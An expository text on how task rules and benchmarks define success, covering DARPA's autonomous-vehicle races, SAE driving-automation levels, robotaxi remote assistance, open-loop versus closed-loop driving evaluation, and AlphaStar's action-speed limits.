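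The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, set a much stricter task in 2004. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle completed a desert course fastest, in ten hours or less. The vehicle had to drive itself the whole way, with nobody on board and no remote control. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) records that 15 teams qualified and two withdrew before the start. Sandstorm, a converted military truck from Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, went farthest, covering 7.4 of the 142 miles (5.2%).

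The gap between 98.2% and 5.2% doesn't measure how much harder driving becomes without human help, because the two vehicles also used different routes, sensors and software. Navlab 5 travelled on highways, and Sandstorm on desert tracks with a hairpin bend on a mountainside.

The two percentages also measure different things. When RALPH failed, a researcher steered for a while and the count of autonomous miles then resumed, but a failure in the desert ended the vehicle's run. Suppose a car's steering fails at random, once every 50 miles on average. If a human drives one mile after each failure, the car steers for 50 of every 51 miles, or about 98% of the trip. If the first failure ends the run, the same car's chance of completing 142 miles is e^(−142/50), or about 6%.

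### The April 2003 rules as a task statement

The April 2003 version of DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* is an unusually complete task statement. It covers the inputs, cases, operating constraints and success check, and explains the purpose behind them. DARPA wanted combat vehicles that could find their way "without the benefit of road signs, pre-programmed routes, etc."

**Inputs.** Vehicles could use their own sensors and any positioning signals freely available to all teams, such as GPS. Teams could not place beacons along the course. Two hours before the start, each team would receive a file listing the course's waypoints, the width of the permitted corridor around them, and the speed limits. DARPA warned that GPS might not work at every waypoint and that the corridor could be narrower than the error in a GPS position, so a vehicle would need to sense its surroundings.

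**Cases covered.** The course would include paved roads, dirt roads, trails and open ground, with obstacles such as ditches, rocks, water and other vehicles. The rules guaranteed that a commercial four-wheel-drive pick-up truck could get past or around everything on the course, so entrants knew they would not fail because the route was impassable.

Under the rules, "all computing and intelligence must be contained onboard while on the Route." Teams could not send a vehicle any signal, whether by radio, light or sound, or touch it, even with a tool or a remotely controlled machine. At one checkpoint, automatic equipment could refuel or clean the vehicle, but no team member could help.

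DARPA's staff needed an emergency stop for runaway vehicles, which meant allowing a human to intervene. The rules kept this from becoming a form of assistance by distinguishing between reasons for a stop. If staff paused a vehicle because of a hazard that was not its fault, it could continue, and they subtracted the waiting time from its total. If they stopped it because it was about to drive off a bridge or leave the course, they disqualified it.

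Even this careful document contained a contradiction. One clause exempted the emergency stop from the ban on outside communication, but another banned every signal except those permitted by the section on positioning equipment, which does not mention the emergency stop. Readers were unlikely to be misled, but software that enforced the second clause literally would have disqualified every vehicle fitted with DARPA's emergency stop.

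DARPA's rules excluded designs that relied on crushing obstacles or pushing them aside, because a vehicle built that way might finish within ten hours without any of the intelligence DARPA wanted. DARPA gave the example of an enormous vehicle that drives in a straight line and climbs over or smashes whatever is in its way. The rule didn't cover occasional collisions. Sandstorm hit three fence posts in the race and pushed against the third for almost two minutes before the post fell, and its distance still counted.

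The winner would be the vehicle with the shortest corrected time, meaning elapsed time minus any credits for delays it did not cause. To finish the eventual 142-mile course within the ten-hour limit, a vehicle had to average at least 14.2 miles per hour, slightly below the 15 to 20 miles per hour that DARPA considered militarily relevant.

The chief judge could change the rules at any time. The listed reasons included allowing promising approaches that the rules had accidentally prohibited, and excluding approaches that sought to win "without demonstrating the desired technical achievement". Most machine learning benchmarks have no equivalent, so a shortcut that satisfies the scoring program gets full marks even when everyone who looks at it agrees that it misses the point.

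The disadvantage of such a power is that entrants cannot be certain in advance what will count. DARPA reduced the uncertainty by reviewing a technical paper from each team months before the race and by encouraging teams to ask early about doubtful methods. The organizers of a benchmark with thousands of automatic submissions could not easily do either.

### Which clauses lasted

The *Public document archive* of Team Overbot, one of the entrants, lists four versions of the rules from late 2002 to April 2003 and labels the last one the first version of the "final" rules. The race shows which conditions were still in force in March 2004.

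| Subject | Rules of April 2003 | Race of March 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Course | Los Angeles to Las Vegas | Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada |
| Human control | None on the course | None on the course |
| Communication | Emergency stop and free positioning signals | Emergency stop, tracking by race staff and positioning signals |
| Course file | Two hours before the start | About three hours before the start |
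| Start | All vehicles together | One at a time, over about two hours |
| Time limit | Ten hours | Ten hours |
| Checkpoint | 150 to 210 miles from the start | Impossible as written, because the course was only 142 miles long |

The 2005 rules kept the constraints on human help and time, and most of the changes concerned logistics. The rules, which DARPA (2006) quotes in a report to Congress, again required "fully autonomous behavior and operation at all times". They also set a maximum weight of 20 tons, whereas the 2003 rules had no limit on size or weight.

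### Fourteen people and a route file

The ban on human help applied only while the vehicle was on the course, and the Red Team made full use of the hours between the release of the course file and the start.

*High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004) describes how the team first tried to build a perfect map of about 50,000 square miles around the likely course. They spent roughly 1,000 working hours correcting road data against aerial photographs, and sent people to drive many of the possible routes and record their positions to within a metre. The 2003 rules allowed this because they prohibited surveying the course only in the last two hours. The area was too large to map well, so the team decided to wait until they knew the route and perfect that instead.

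On the morning of the race, they received a file with 2,586 waypoints and processed it in these steps:

1. A program planned a path through the corridor, favouring roads that the team had already driven and avoiding steep ground.
2. A server divided the path into segments and distributed them among 14 human editors.
3. Each editor compared the path with aerial images, elevation data and the recorded drives, moved it where it looked wrong, and set a maximum speed at each point.
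4. The server combined the segments and estimated the finishing time.
5. Supervisors raised or lowered the speeds to suit the team's strategy for the race.

Sandstorm then followed this path, using its sensors to adjust for obstacles and for errors in its estimated position.

Even if the 14 editors worked only one hour each, together they spent more time on the route than the ten hours a vehicle was allowed for driving it. People judged which ground was passable and how fast to cross it, which are large parts of driving. The rules still allowed human input, but only before the start, so people could not respond to a parked vehicle, a patch of dust or a mistake by the steering software.

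This was within the rules, though it fit poorly with the stated aim of operating without pre-programmed routes. DARPA does not seem to have objected, since its final report listed "multiterabyte terrain data collection and planning" among the race's noteworthy technologies. An army with good maps might well want its vehicles to use them, but a race meant to test vehicles for entering unfamiliar territory at short notice would need a different rule, such as releasing the waypoints one at a time during the drive.

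### Did the editing help?

Sandstorm went further than any other vehicle in 2004, but the planned path contributed to its two most serious mishaps. After about 23 minutes it hit a large boulder. The path there ran about a metre left of the centre of the road, and the team's software let the vehicle deviate very little from it. Sandstorm had detected the boulder, and Urmson and colleagues concluded that the vehicle would have steered around it if the software had let it deviate further.

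Two minutes later, Sandstorm reached the hairpin. A sharp angle in the planned path caused its software to discard reasonable laser measurements. Sandstorm continued by GPS alone, cut the corner by 1.5 to 2 metres and slid off the edge of the track. Errors in the GPS position, the angular path and the steering method contributed about equally.

Team Overbot (2005) concluded that manual planning was "not greatly helpful", noting that the Red Team's vehicle had crashed three times in eight miles. This is a rival's opinion and rests on a single run. The collisions with the fence posts came from a known weakness in the onboard software, which detected the posts but did not plan a way around them, so they are little evidence about the effect of the editing. Measuring that effect would require running the same vehicle over the same course with and without an edited path, which the race was not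 designed to do.

Team Overbot also reported that another entrant, Digital Auto Drive, had privately admitted that its vehicle did little more than follow the centre line between waypoints as precisely as possible. It officially reached mile 6.0, the third-best distance. If this is true, a vehicle could get far by the standards of that race while barely sensing the road, much as programs have answered questions about photographs without using the photographs.

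DARPA tried to prevent this in 2005. At a conference for prospective entrants, the programme manager announced that the course would include obstacles that would stop any vehicle that failed to detect them. "GPS navigation alone will not lead to success," DARPA said. The agency also closed the general area of the course to teams from 29 July, more than two months before the race, which ruled out a local survey like the Red Team's in 2004. It still gave out the exact route two hours before the start, so editing remained possible.

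### The 2005 race

Twenty-three vehicles attempted a 132-mile course on 8 October 2005, and all but one went further than Sandstorm had in 2004. Stanley, a Volkswagen from Stanford University, finished in 6 hours and 53 minutes and won the prize, which had been raised to $2 million. The table gives the official average speeds of the five vehicles that finished.

| Team | Average speed (mph) | Within ten hours |
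|---|---|---|
| Stanford Racing | 19.1 | Yes |
| Red Team | 18.6 | Yes |
| Red Team Too | 18.2 | Yes |
| Gray Team | 17.5 | Yes |
| Team TerraMax | 10.2 | No |

TerraMax, a very large truck, had to stop at sunset after about 80 miles. It spent the night on the course with its engine running and finished the next day. DARPA described this as more than 24 hours of autonomous operation without human intervention, except for commands to stop and resume and the addition of five gallons of diesel. Because DARPA listed the exceptions, readers can decide whether they matter. The 2003 rules allowed refuelling only by automatic equipment at the checkpoint.

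The Red Team again prepared its routes in advance, this time for two vehicles. In *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain*, Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues (2005) explain that this preparation included setting speeds, detailing the path and checking the result. They add that without it, robots could not yet match good drivers in these respects. *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain* also credits a "human-based preplanning system" with making the vehicles more reliable. The team's vehicles came second and third, but as in 2004, the results do not show how much the planning contributed.

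The race showed that a vehicle could cover 132 miles of desert track with nobody steering, braking or sending it advice, but not that one could drive in a town. DARPA noted that operating close to people in urban areas remained a challenge.

### Who drives, who takes over, and where

Navlab 5 and Stanley have both been called self-driving. The engineering organisation SAE International first issued the standard J3016 in 2014 to replace such labels with more exact ones. It defines six levels of driving automation by how the system and a human divide the work.

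The standard defines the driving task as the moment-by-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the surroundings. Choosing a destination and a route is not part of the task. A system's level depends on who performs each part of the task, who takes over if the system cannot continue, and where the system is designed to work. The table follows the 2021 edition.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over | Where |
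|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, human the other | Human | Human | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Human, on request | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical human could drive |

Navlab 5 would be at Level 1, because it steered while a person controlled the speed and watched the road. The desert racers would be at Level 4, although the standard is meant for vehicles on public roads. The Red Team's editors are harder to place, because they chose the exact line and the speed at each point, which is more than choosing a route, but they did it before the driving began.

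The limited conditions are called the operational design domain. They can include the type of road, geographical area, weather, time of day and maximum speed. In a task statement, the operational design domain defines the cases covered. A Level 4 claim means little without it, since a shuttle that circles a private car park in dry weather and a taxi that serves a whole city could both be at Level 4.

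A system's level depends on the role its manufacturer designed it to fill, not on how well it fills that role. Sandstorm would be at Level 4 even though it left the road after 7.4 miles. The levels therefore provide a constraint on human help during operation, but no way to check whether the system succeeds.

"Taking over" also has a narrower meaning at Level 4 than passengers might expect. When the system cannot continue, it has to bring the vehicle to a reasonably safe stop, but it does not have to complete the trip. A robotaxi that pulls over and waits for help has done what Level 4 requires, even if its passenger has not reached their destination.

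### Remote assistance and remote driving

Robotaxi companies employ people to help vehicles in this position. J3016 distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. In remote assistance, the person supplies information or advice so that the trip can continue, but the system still does the driving. A remote assistant might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a way around a parked lorry.

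Vay, a German company, uses remote driving to deliver rental cars in Las Vegas. Its staff use a steering wheel and screens to drive the empty car to the customer, who then gets in and drives it. The car is not driverless during delivery, because a person is driving it from elsewhere.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its service as remote assistance. According to its 2024 account, a car in an unclear situation can send a question to a human agent, who sees the camera images and answers or proposes a path. The car's software takes the response into account but remains in control and can reject it.

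Some services have kept a person in the car. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's employees sat in the driver's seat. Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without a monitor in January 2026. A monitor who can stop the car resembles DARPA's emergency stop. In DARPA's desert race, however, a stop to prevent bad driving ended the run and appeared in the results, while a taxi trip can resume and the public may never learn that the monitor acted.

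### What companies disclose and regulators count

The most detailed public figures on how often remote staff help robotaxis are from Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi business. In November 2023, the *New York Times* reported that workers at Cruise, then owned by General Motors, intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time on average, and that many of these sessions were quick confirmations.

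These figures are consistent but give very different impressions. Suppose a car averages 12 miles per hour in city traffic and asks for help every 4 miles, or once every 20 minutes. If each request takes 36 seconds, the car receives help 3% of the time. A reader given only the percentage may think help is rare, while one given only the mileage may think a person is constantly at the controls. A useful disclosure would include the number of requests, their length, and what the assistant did.

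Waymo has disclosed its staffing instead. In February 2026, it told Senator Edward Markey, who had been asking robotaxi companies about their remote workers, that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 vehicles. With about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, they cannot be driving the whole fleet continuously. But the ratio doesn't show how many requests they handle. If each assistant were busy for half of every hour, 70 assistants would handle 4,200 requests an hour at 30 seconds per request, or 420 at five minutes per request.

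Regulators mostly count things other than how often a car gets human help. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US federal regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use during the 30 seconds before impact. These reports don't show how often people helped the cars. California's disengagement reports counted how often a test vehicle left autonomous mode because of a failure or because safety required it. Getting an answer from a human assistant does not switch off autonomous mode, so a car could request advice on every trip and have no disengagements.

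### The dispute over "driverless"

Waymo defends the word on the grounds that the car performs the driving task itself. The car steers, brakes and reacts to pedestrians without waiting for a person, and a remote assistant on an unreliable mobile connection could not do those things in time. A car that asks for help is still driving, just as a pilot who asks air traffic control for advice is still flying the aircraft. On this view, the system is responsible for safety whether or not an assistant answers, and the assistant affects only how soon the passenger arrives.

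Critics such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks object that the public understands "self-driving" to mean that the car drives without human help. Cars are likely to request help in difficult situations, so even rare assistance may supply much of the judgement that the task was supposed to demand of the software. Advice can also affect safety, because a car may enter a closed lane if an assistant wrongly reports that it is open. The software can reject the advice, but that is little protection if it requested help because it could not determine whether the lane was open.

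This disagreement is partly about words, because the two sides have different tasks in mind. A car that receives advice can be at Level 4 under J3016, but a single answer from a remote assistant would have disqualified it under DARPA's 2003 rules. Both rules are clear, but customers can't tell which one a company means by "driverless" unless it says so.

The remaining question, how much the system depends on its human assistants, is factual, and the input-removal test suggests a way to answer it. Researchers could cut off the assistance on a sample of trips and record how many cars reached their destination, how many stopped safely before arriving, and how many stopped somewhere dangerous or obstructive. If nearly all of them arrived, the assistants would be a convenience. If many stopped safely but never arrived, Waymo's safety claim would hold, but the service would still depend on people.

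On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and the waiting cars stood in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and later said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so they could act more decisively.

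## Predicting a driver's path versus driving the car

The Waymo cars that waited at dark traffic lights in San Francisco added to the congestion they then had to drive through. Every driver affects what happens next, if only by moving the car. Yet researchers often test driving models on recordings, where the model's output can't change what happens next.

In the usual version of this test, the model receives a moment of recorded sensor data and predicts the car's path over the next few seconds. The score is the average distance between the predicted path and the one the human driver took. This is an open-loop test, because the model's outputs do not affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the car, in a simulator or on a road, and the next input is what the sensors detect from the new position.

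### Why these are different tasks

The formal statement averages the loss over cases drawn from a distribution D. In an open-loop test, D consists of situations that human drivers got into, and it is the same for every model. In a closed-loop test, the situations depend on how the model drives. A model that drifts towards the kerb ends up close to it, where human drivers rarely are, so the training data contain few examples of how to steer away.

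The measure of success also differs between the two tasks, because distance from the human's path penalises good alternatives. Suppose half of all drivers pass an obstacle 2 metres to its left and half pass 2 metres to its right. A model that always predicts the left-hand path has a squared error of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, for an average of 8. A model that predicts a path straight into the obstacle is always 2 metres out, which gives the lowest possible average, 4, even though a car following that path would crash.

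### How small errors add up

Suppose a model has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step, and a drive lasts T steps. In an open-loop test, the car is reset to the human's recorded path after every prediction, so the expected number of mistakes is εT, or 0.1 if ε is 1 in 10,000 and T is 1,000.

In a closed-loop test, a mistake may also spoil the steps that follow. The first mistake occurs at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), since the t − 1 steps before it must all be correct. If the car never recovers, it is off course for T − t + 1 steps, counting the step with the mistake. The expected number of steps off course is therefore

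Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1) = T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε,

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. With the same numbers, this comes to about 48 steps. About 90% of drives have no mistakes at all, and the rest spend an average of roughly 500 steps off course. At ten steps per second, the whole drive takes less than two minutes.

When εT is small, the formula is close to εT²/2. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the open-loop figure to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the closed-loop figure to 187. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the general result to Ross and Bagnell, who showed in 2010 that an imitator's total error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

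This is a worst case because it assumes the car never gets back on course. If the car recovers after ten steps, each mistake keeps it off course for about ten steps, and the expected total is about 1. A model's ability to recover can therefore matter more than its error rate, and a recording of good driving hardly tests that ability.

### Steering error and completed trips

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well open-loop error predicts driving performance. They trained 45 models to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator, while an automatic expert controlled the speed. They calculated open-loop error by comparing each model's steering with the expert's on recorded drives. They then had the models attempt 25 trips in a town and weather absent from the training data.

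Among the better half of the models, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in magnitude, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. (Leaving out the worse half narrows the range of scores, which tends to lower a correlation.) Two models with the same error in the new town, 0.0066, completed 4% and 56% of their trips. Of two other models with similar errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

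Changing the test data raised the correlation to 0.54 with recordings in which the researchers had disturbed the expert's steering, and to 0.77 with images from two extra cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right. Both changes give the model views like those it would have after going off course, so the improvement is what we would expect if its errors compound.

### Good scores on nuScenes without cameras

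Much of the research on planning a path from camera images has used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, most of them from Boston and Singapore. Two of the leading models in 2023, UniAD and VAD, interpreted the road and the surrounding traffic before planning a path.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network to predict a car's path without any information about its surroundings. The input was 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, straight or right. The predicted path's average error over the next three seconds was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD. Its predicted paths had slightly more collisions (0.19% against 0.14%), a difference of two or three cases in 4,819. Zhai and colleagues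 call their model an "impractical toy" that could not drive in the real world.

The command was not a legitimate input because it came from the path the model had to predict. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set it to "left" if the human driver moved more than 2 metres to the left in the next three seconds. Without the command, the model's error rose to 0.35 metres, still lower than VAD's.

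Comparisons on nuScenes were also unreliable because research teams calculated the scores differently, as *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) notes. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore scored all the models with the same code. They also built a network that used no camera input, and removed the car's past positions from its input because a human driver had produced them. In the table, "own motion" means the car's current speed, acceleration and rate of turn.

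| Model | Average error (metres) | Collisions | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Small network, own motion and command | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |

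Predicting that the car would continue straight gave a lower average error than either UniAD or VAD when those models had only camera input. One reason is that 73.9% of the dataset is straight driving.

Li and colleagues then applied the input-removal test to VAD. With blank images, VAD could no longer detect anything around the car, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images intact and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

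A car can always measure its own speed, but in a recording that speed reflects what the human driver has already decided. If the driver is braking for a red light, a model can predict the stop from the falling speed alone, without detecting the light. When the model is driving, no human brakes first, so the speed no longer provides this information, as it did in the open-loop test.

The last column of the table shows a measure that Li and colleagues added, the share of predicted paths that cross the road edge. By this measure, the small network did worse than both versions of UniAD and VAD with cameras and own motion, but better than VAD with cameras only. The measure also revealed a fault in the step UniAD used to move its paths away from other road users, which cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. The measure is itself flawed, because a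 car that stays still will rarely cross the edge. When the researchers set VAD's speed reading to zero, VAD predicted that the car would barely move, and its road-edge score improved.

### Rankings that reverse

The nuScenes results show that a model can score well without sensing the road, but the models never drove in those experiments. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested the same planners on both predicting a driver's path and driving. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, which gives planners a map and the exact positions of other road users instead of images. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's path matches the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score comes from 15-second simulated drives and covers collisions, staying on the road,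 progress and comfort. Both scores have a maximum of 100, and in the closed-loop results below, other vehicles react to the planner.

| Planner | Method | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small network given the route's centre line and the car's recent motion | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | More complex learned model | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned model that does not receive the car's own motion | 64 | 72 |
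| IDM | Fixed rule: follow the centre line and keep a safe distance | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 variants of the IDM rule and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with learned changes to the later part of the path | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score, but IDM, a rule from 2000, drove much better. In one scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road, so it got a low open-loop score and a high closed-loop one. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but when it drove, its small errors accumulated until it left the road.

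PDM-Hybrid shows that the open-loop score can be a poor measure of driving. The simulator uses only the first two seconds of a planned path to steer the car, so Dauner and colleagues kept those two seconds unchanged and trained a network to adjust the rest. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove.

The closed-loop scores have weaknesses too. PDM-Closed picks its path with a scoring function that closely resembles the test's own, and the simulated traffic is unrealistically passive because it follows the IDM rule. Replaying the human driver's actual path scored only 80, partly because the simulator's controller sometimes drifts off the given path, so a planner that beats this score has not necessarily driven better than a person.

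### The case for open-loop tests

Testing an unproven model on a public road is dangerous and expensive, and nobody can repeat the same traffic for a second model. Simulators avoid the danger, but artists and engineers build most of them by hand, so the images differ from what a real camera would record. Simulated traffic can also behave oddly. In nuPlan, objects may suddenly appear in front of a planner that drives faster than the human did. On one CARLA benchmark, the same model's score may vary by about 5 points out of 100 between runs.

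An open-loop test uses real images, costs little and gives the same result each time. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), such tests are useful for measuring how well a model fits recorded paths or human preferences but cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other drivers or recovery.

Open-loop error may also be a good guide when a team is improving a single design. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result from Waymo in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship as Waymo trained one family of models with more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between different designs, yet researchers most often use open-loop scores to claim that one design beats another.

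### Scoring the consequences of a path

One compromise is to keep the real images but stop rewarding closeness to the human. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark in which the model sees one recorded moment and commits to a path for four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The score for each scene is

no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × safe distance + 2 × comfort)/12,

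with every term between 0 and 1. A safe, comfortable path that covers 80% of the achievable distance scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. A path that leaves the road scores 0, however close it is to the human's.

The benchmark's developers also removed easy scenes. On the full dataset, a baseline that kept its speed and direction constant scored 79%, compared with 91% for the human drivers. The developers discarded scenes where this baseline scored above 80%, as well as those where the human scored below 80%, often because of labelling errors. This lowered the baseline's score to 22% and raised the human's to 95%. On the final test set, camera input clearly helped, unlike on nuScenes. Models with cameras scored between 83.4 and 84.0, while a network given only the car's own motion and a navigation command scored 65.6. The navigation command was also a legitimate input this time, because it came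 from the map instead of the human's future path.

NAVSIM still cannot show whether a model recovers from its own errors, because the model plans only once. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adds a second stage to test this. Before testing, software uses the recording to build a three-dimensional reconstruction of each scene. It then renders an average of 12 views per scene, showing what the cameras would have seen from other positions up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver ended up. The model plans a path from the original view and then from each rendered one. Views close to where its first path ended count most towards the second-stage score, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

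The second stage seems to test what it should. One camera-based model scored 62.3 on the original images and 61.0 on rendered copies of them, so rendering had little effect on the score. From the displaced positions, the model's score fell to 44.2, although it interpreted the images almost as well as before. The score probably fell because the model had not learned to plan from positions human drivers are rarely in.

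### How well the newer scores predict driving

Cao and colleagues checked their method by comparing its scores with closed-loop results in nuPlan for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage test like NAVSIM's and almost none for distance from the human's path. The method needed 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop simulation, although preparing each scene took one to two hours of computing. This evidence is limited because nuPlan gives planners exact positions instead of images, while the benchmark is mainly meant to test models that work from images.

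Results from CARLA are less encouraging. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of one design on longer and busier routes than Codevilla and colleagues had used. Their driving score was the share of each route completed, reduced for every violation. The best open-loop measure from the 2018 study checks only whether the model steers left, right or straight when the expert does. Its correlation with completed trips in that study was 0.65, but its correlation with the new driving score was only 0.22. NAVSIM's score also predicted driving less well in CARLA than it had in nuPlan.

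Aich and colleagues propose giving more weight to errors in situations where the model's uncertainty is high. They estimate uncertainty by running the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how much its outputs vary. Their measure reached a correlation of 0.69, which was 0.08 higher than the best earlier measure. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because the measure combines several kinds of error with optimised weights.

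Wang and colleagues collected published results and reached a more favourable conclusion about NAVSIM. They found eight methods with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, and only three of the 28 pairs of methods were in the opposite order. For seven methods with a published distance error, they found no significant correlation between that error and the driving score. UniAD had the lowest error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

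The 0.90 does not necessarily contradict the weaker result from Aich and colleagues. The eight methods range from 46 to 89 points on Bench2Drive, and almost any reasonable test can separate methods that far apart. Variants of one design are harder to tell apart. Eight methods is also a small sample, and they differ in their cameras, network sizes and training data.

Even among the eight, one method, SafeDrive, had seriously mismatched rankings. It came third on NAVSIM, with the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which brings penalties for driving too slowly. Their own data make that doubtful, because the version of the Bench2Drive score they used reports slow driving separately, and SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two methods that overtook it in the closed-loop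 ranking. The drop remains unexplained, and a team choosing between methods by their NAVSIM scores could not have predicted it.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats good results on nuScenes, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive as three different claims. It recommends that researchers report at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts.

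Almost all of this evidence compares one kind of computer test with another. Cao and colleagues state that they have not shown a link between their scores and driving on real roads. Aich and colleagues tested physical vehicles, but only small robots and a remote-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza. On the car's longer routes, the plain average error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better than their new measure did.

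## Speed, computing and access limits in games and puzzles

A computer game is the same game whether a person or a program plays it, but a win can mean different things depending on the player's limits. Choi (2020), in *AlphaStar*, a thesis on a program that plays StarCraft, gives the example of chess. Without a time limit, chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, while a limit of one microsecond makes it a contest in writing fast code, with little opportunity to plan.

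DARPA wrote its limits down before its desert race. Developers of game-playing programs have often had to argue about theirs after announcing a result.

### AlphaStar's ten wins

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players mine resources, build bases and command armies in real time. A player with the smaller army can often win a battle by controlling individual units more skilfully, so speed matters as well as strategy.

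In December 2018, AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat two professional StarCraft II players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by five games to none. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement published that January, said that the matches took place "without any game restrictions". DeepMind had not simplified the game, but every match used the same map and only one of the game's three races, or playable sides, which was not the race TLO normally plays.

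AlphaStar received a list of all the visible units on the whole map, with their properties, and sent its commands straight to the game instead of using a screen and mouse. A human sees about one screenful of the map at a time and has to move a camera to see the rest. AlphaStar could not see units that the game hides from human players.

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to react. It concluded that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions, not through "superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". Five days later, it clarified that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire keys and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

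### What the averages left out

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined recordings of the matches. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions per minute over five seconds, and MaNa peaked at 615. But MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either any orders. AlphaStar's came in a battle and consisted mostly of precisely timed commands. As a quick check, Korzekwa played a game himself with many deliberately useless clicks. His rate rose from 50 to 130, and he did about as well as before.

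He then looked at 15 recordings of professionals playing each other. In battle, they mostly peaked at between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and he could not confidently identify any peaks above 450. One player won with a peak of 215. In its wins against MaNa, AlphaStar always peaked at nearly 500 or more. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed had probably made a substantial difference, though he had to judge by eye which moments counted as battles and does not consider himself an expert on the game.

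DeepMind had capped AlphaStar's speed at 600 actions per minute over any five seconds and 300 over a full minute. It took these limits from statistics on human play, which would include useless clicks like MaNa's. The five-second limit allowed 50 actions, and AlphaStar could use all 50 within one second. So the cap matched how often people press keys, but it let AlphaStar take useful actions faster than people can.

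However, speed alone does not explain AlphaStar's wins, even if it was necessary. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues point out in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that earlier programs had performed tens of thousands of actions per minute or viewed the whole map at once, but none had beaten a professional or even a strong amateur.

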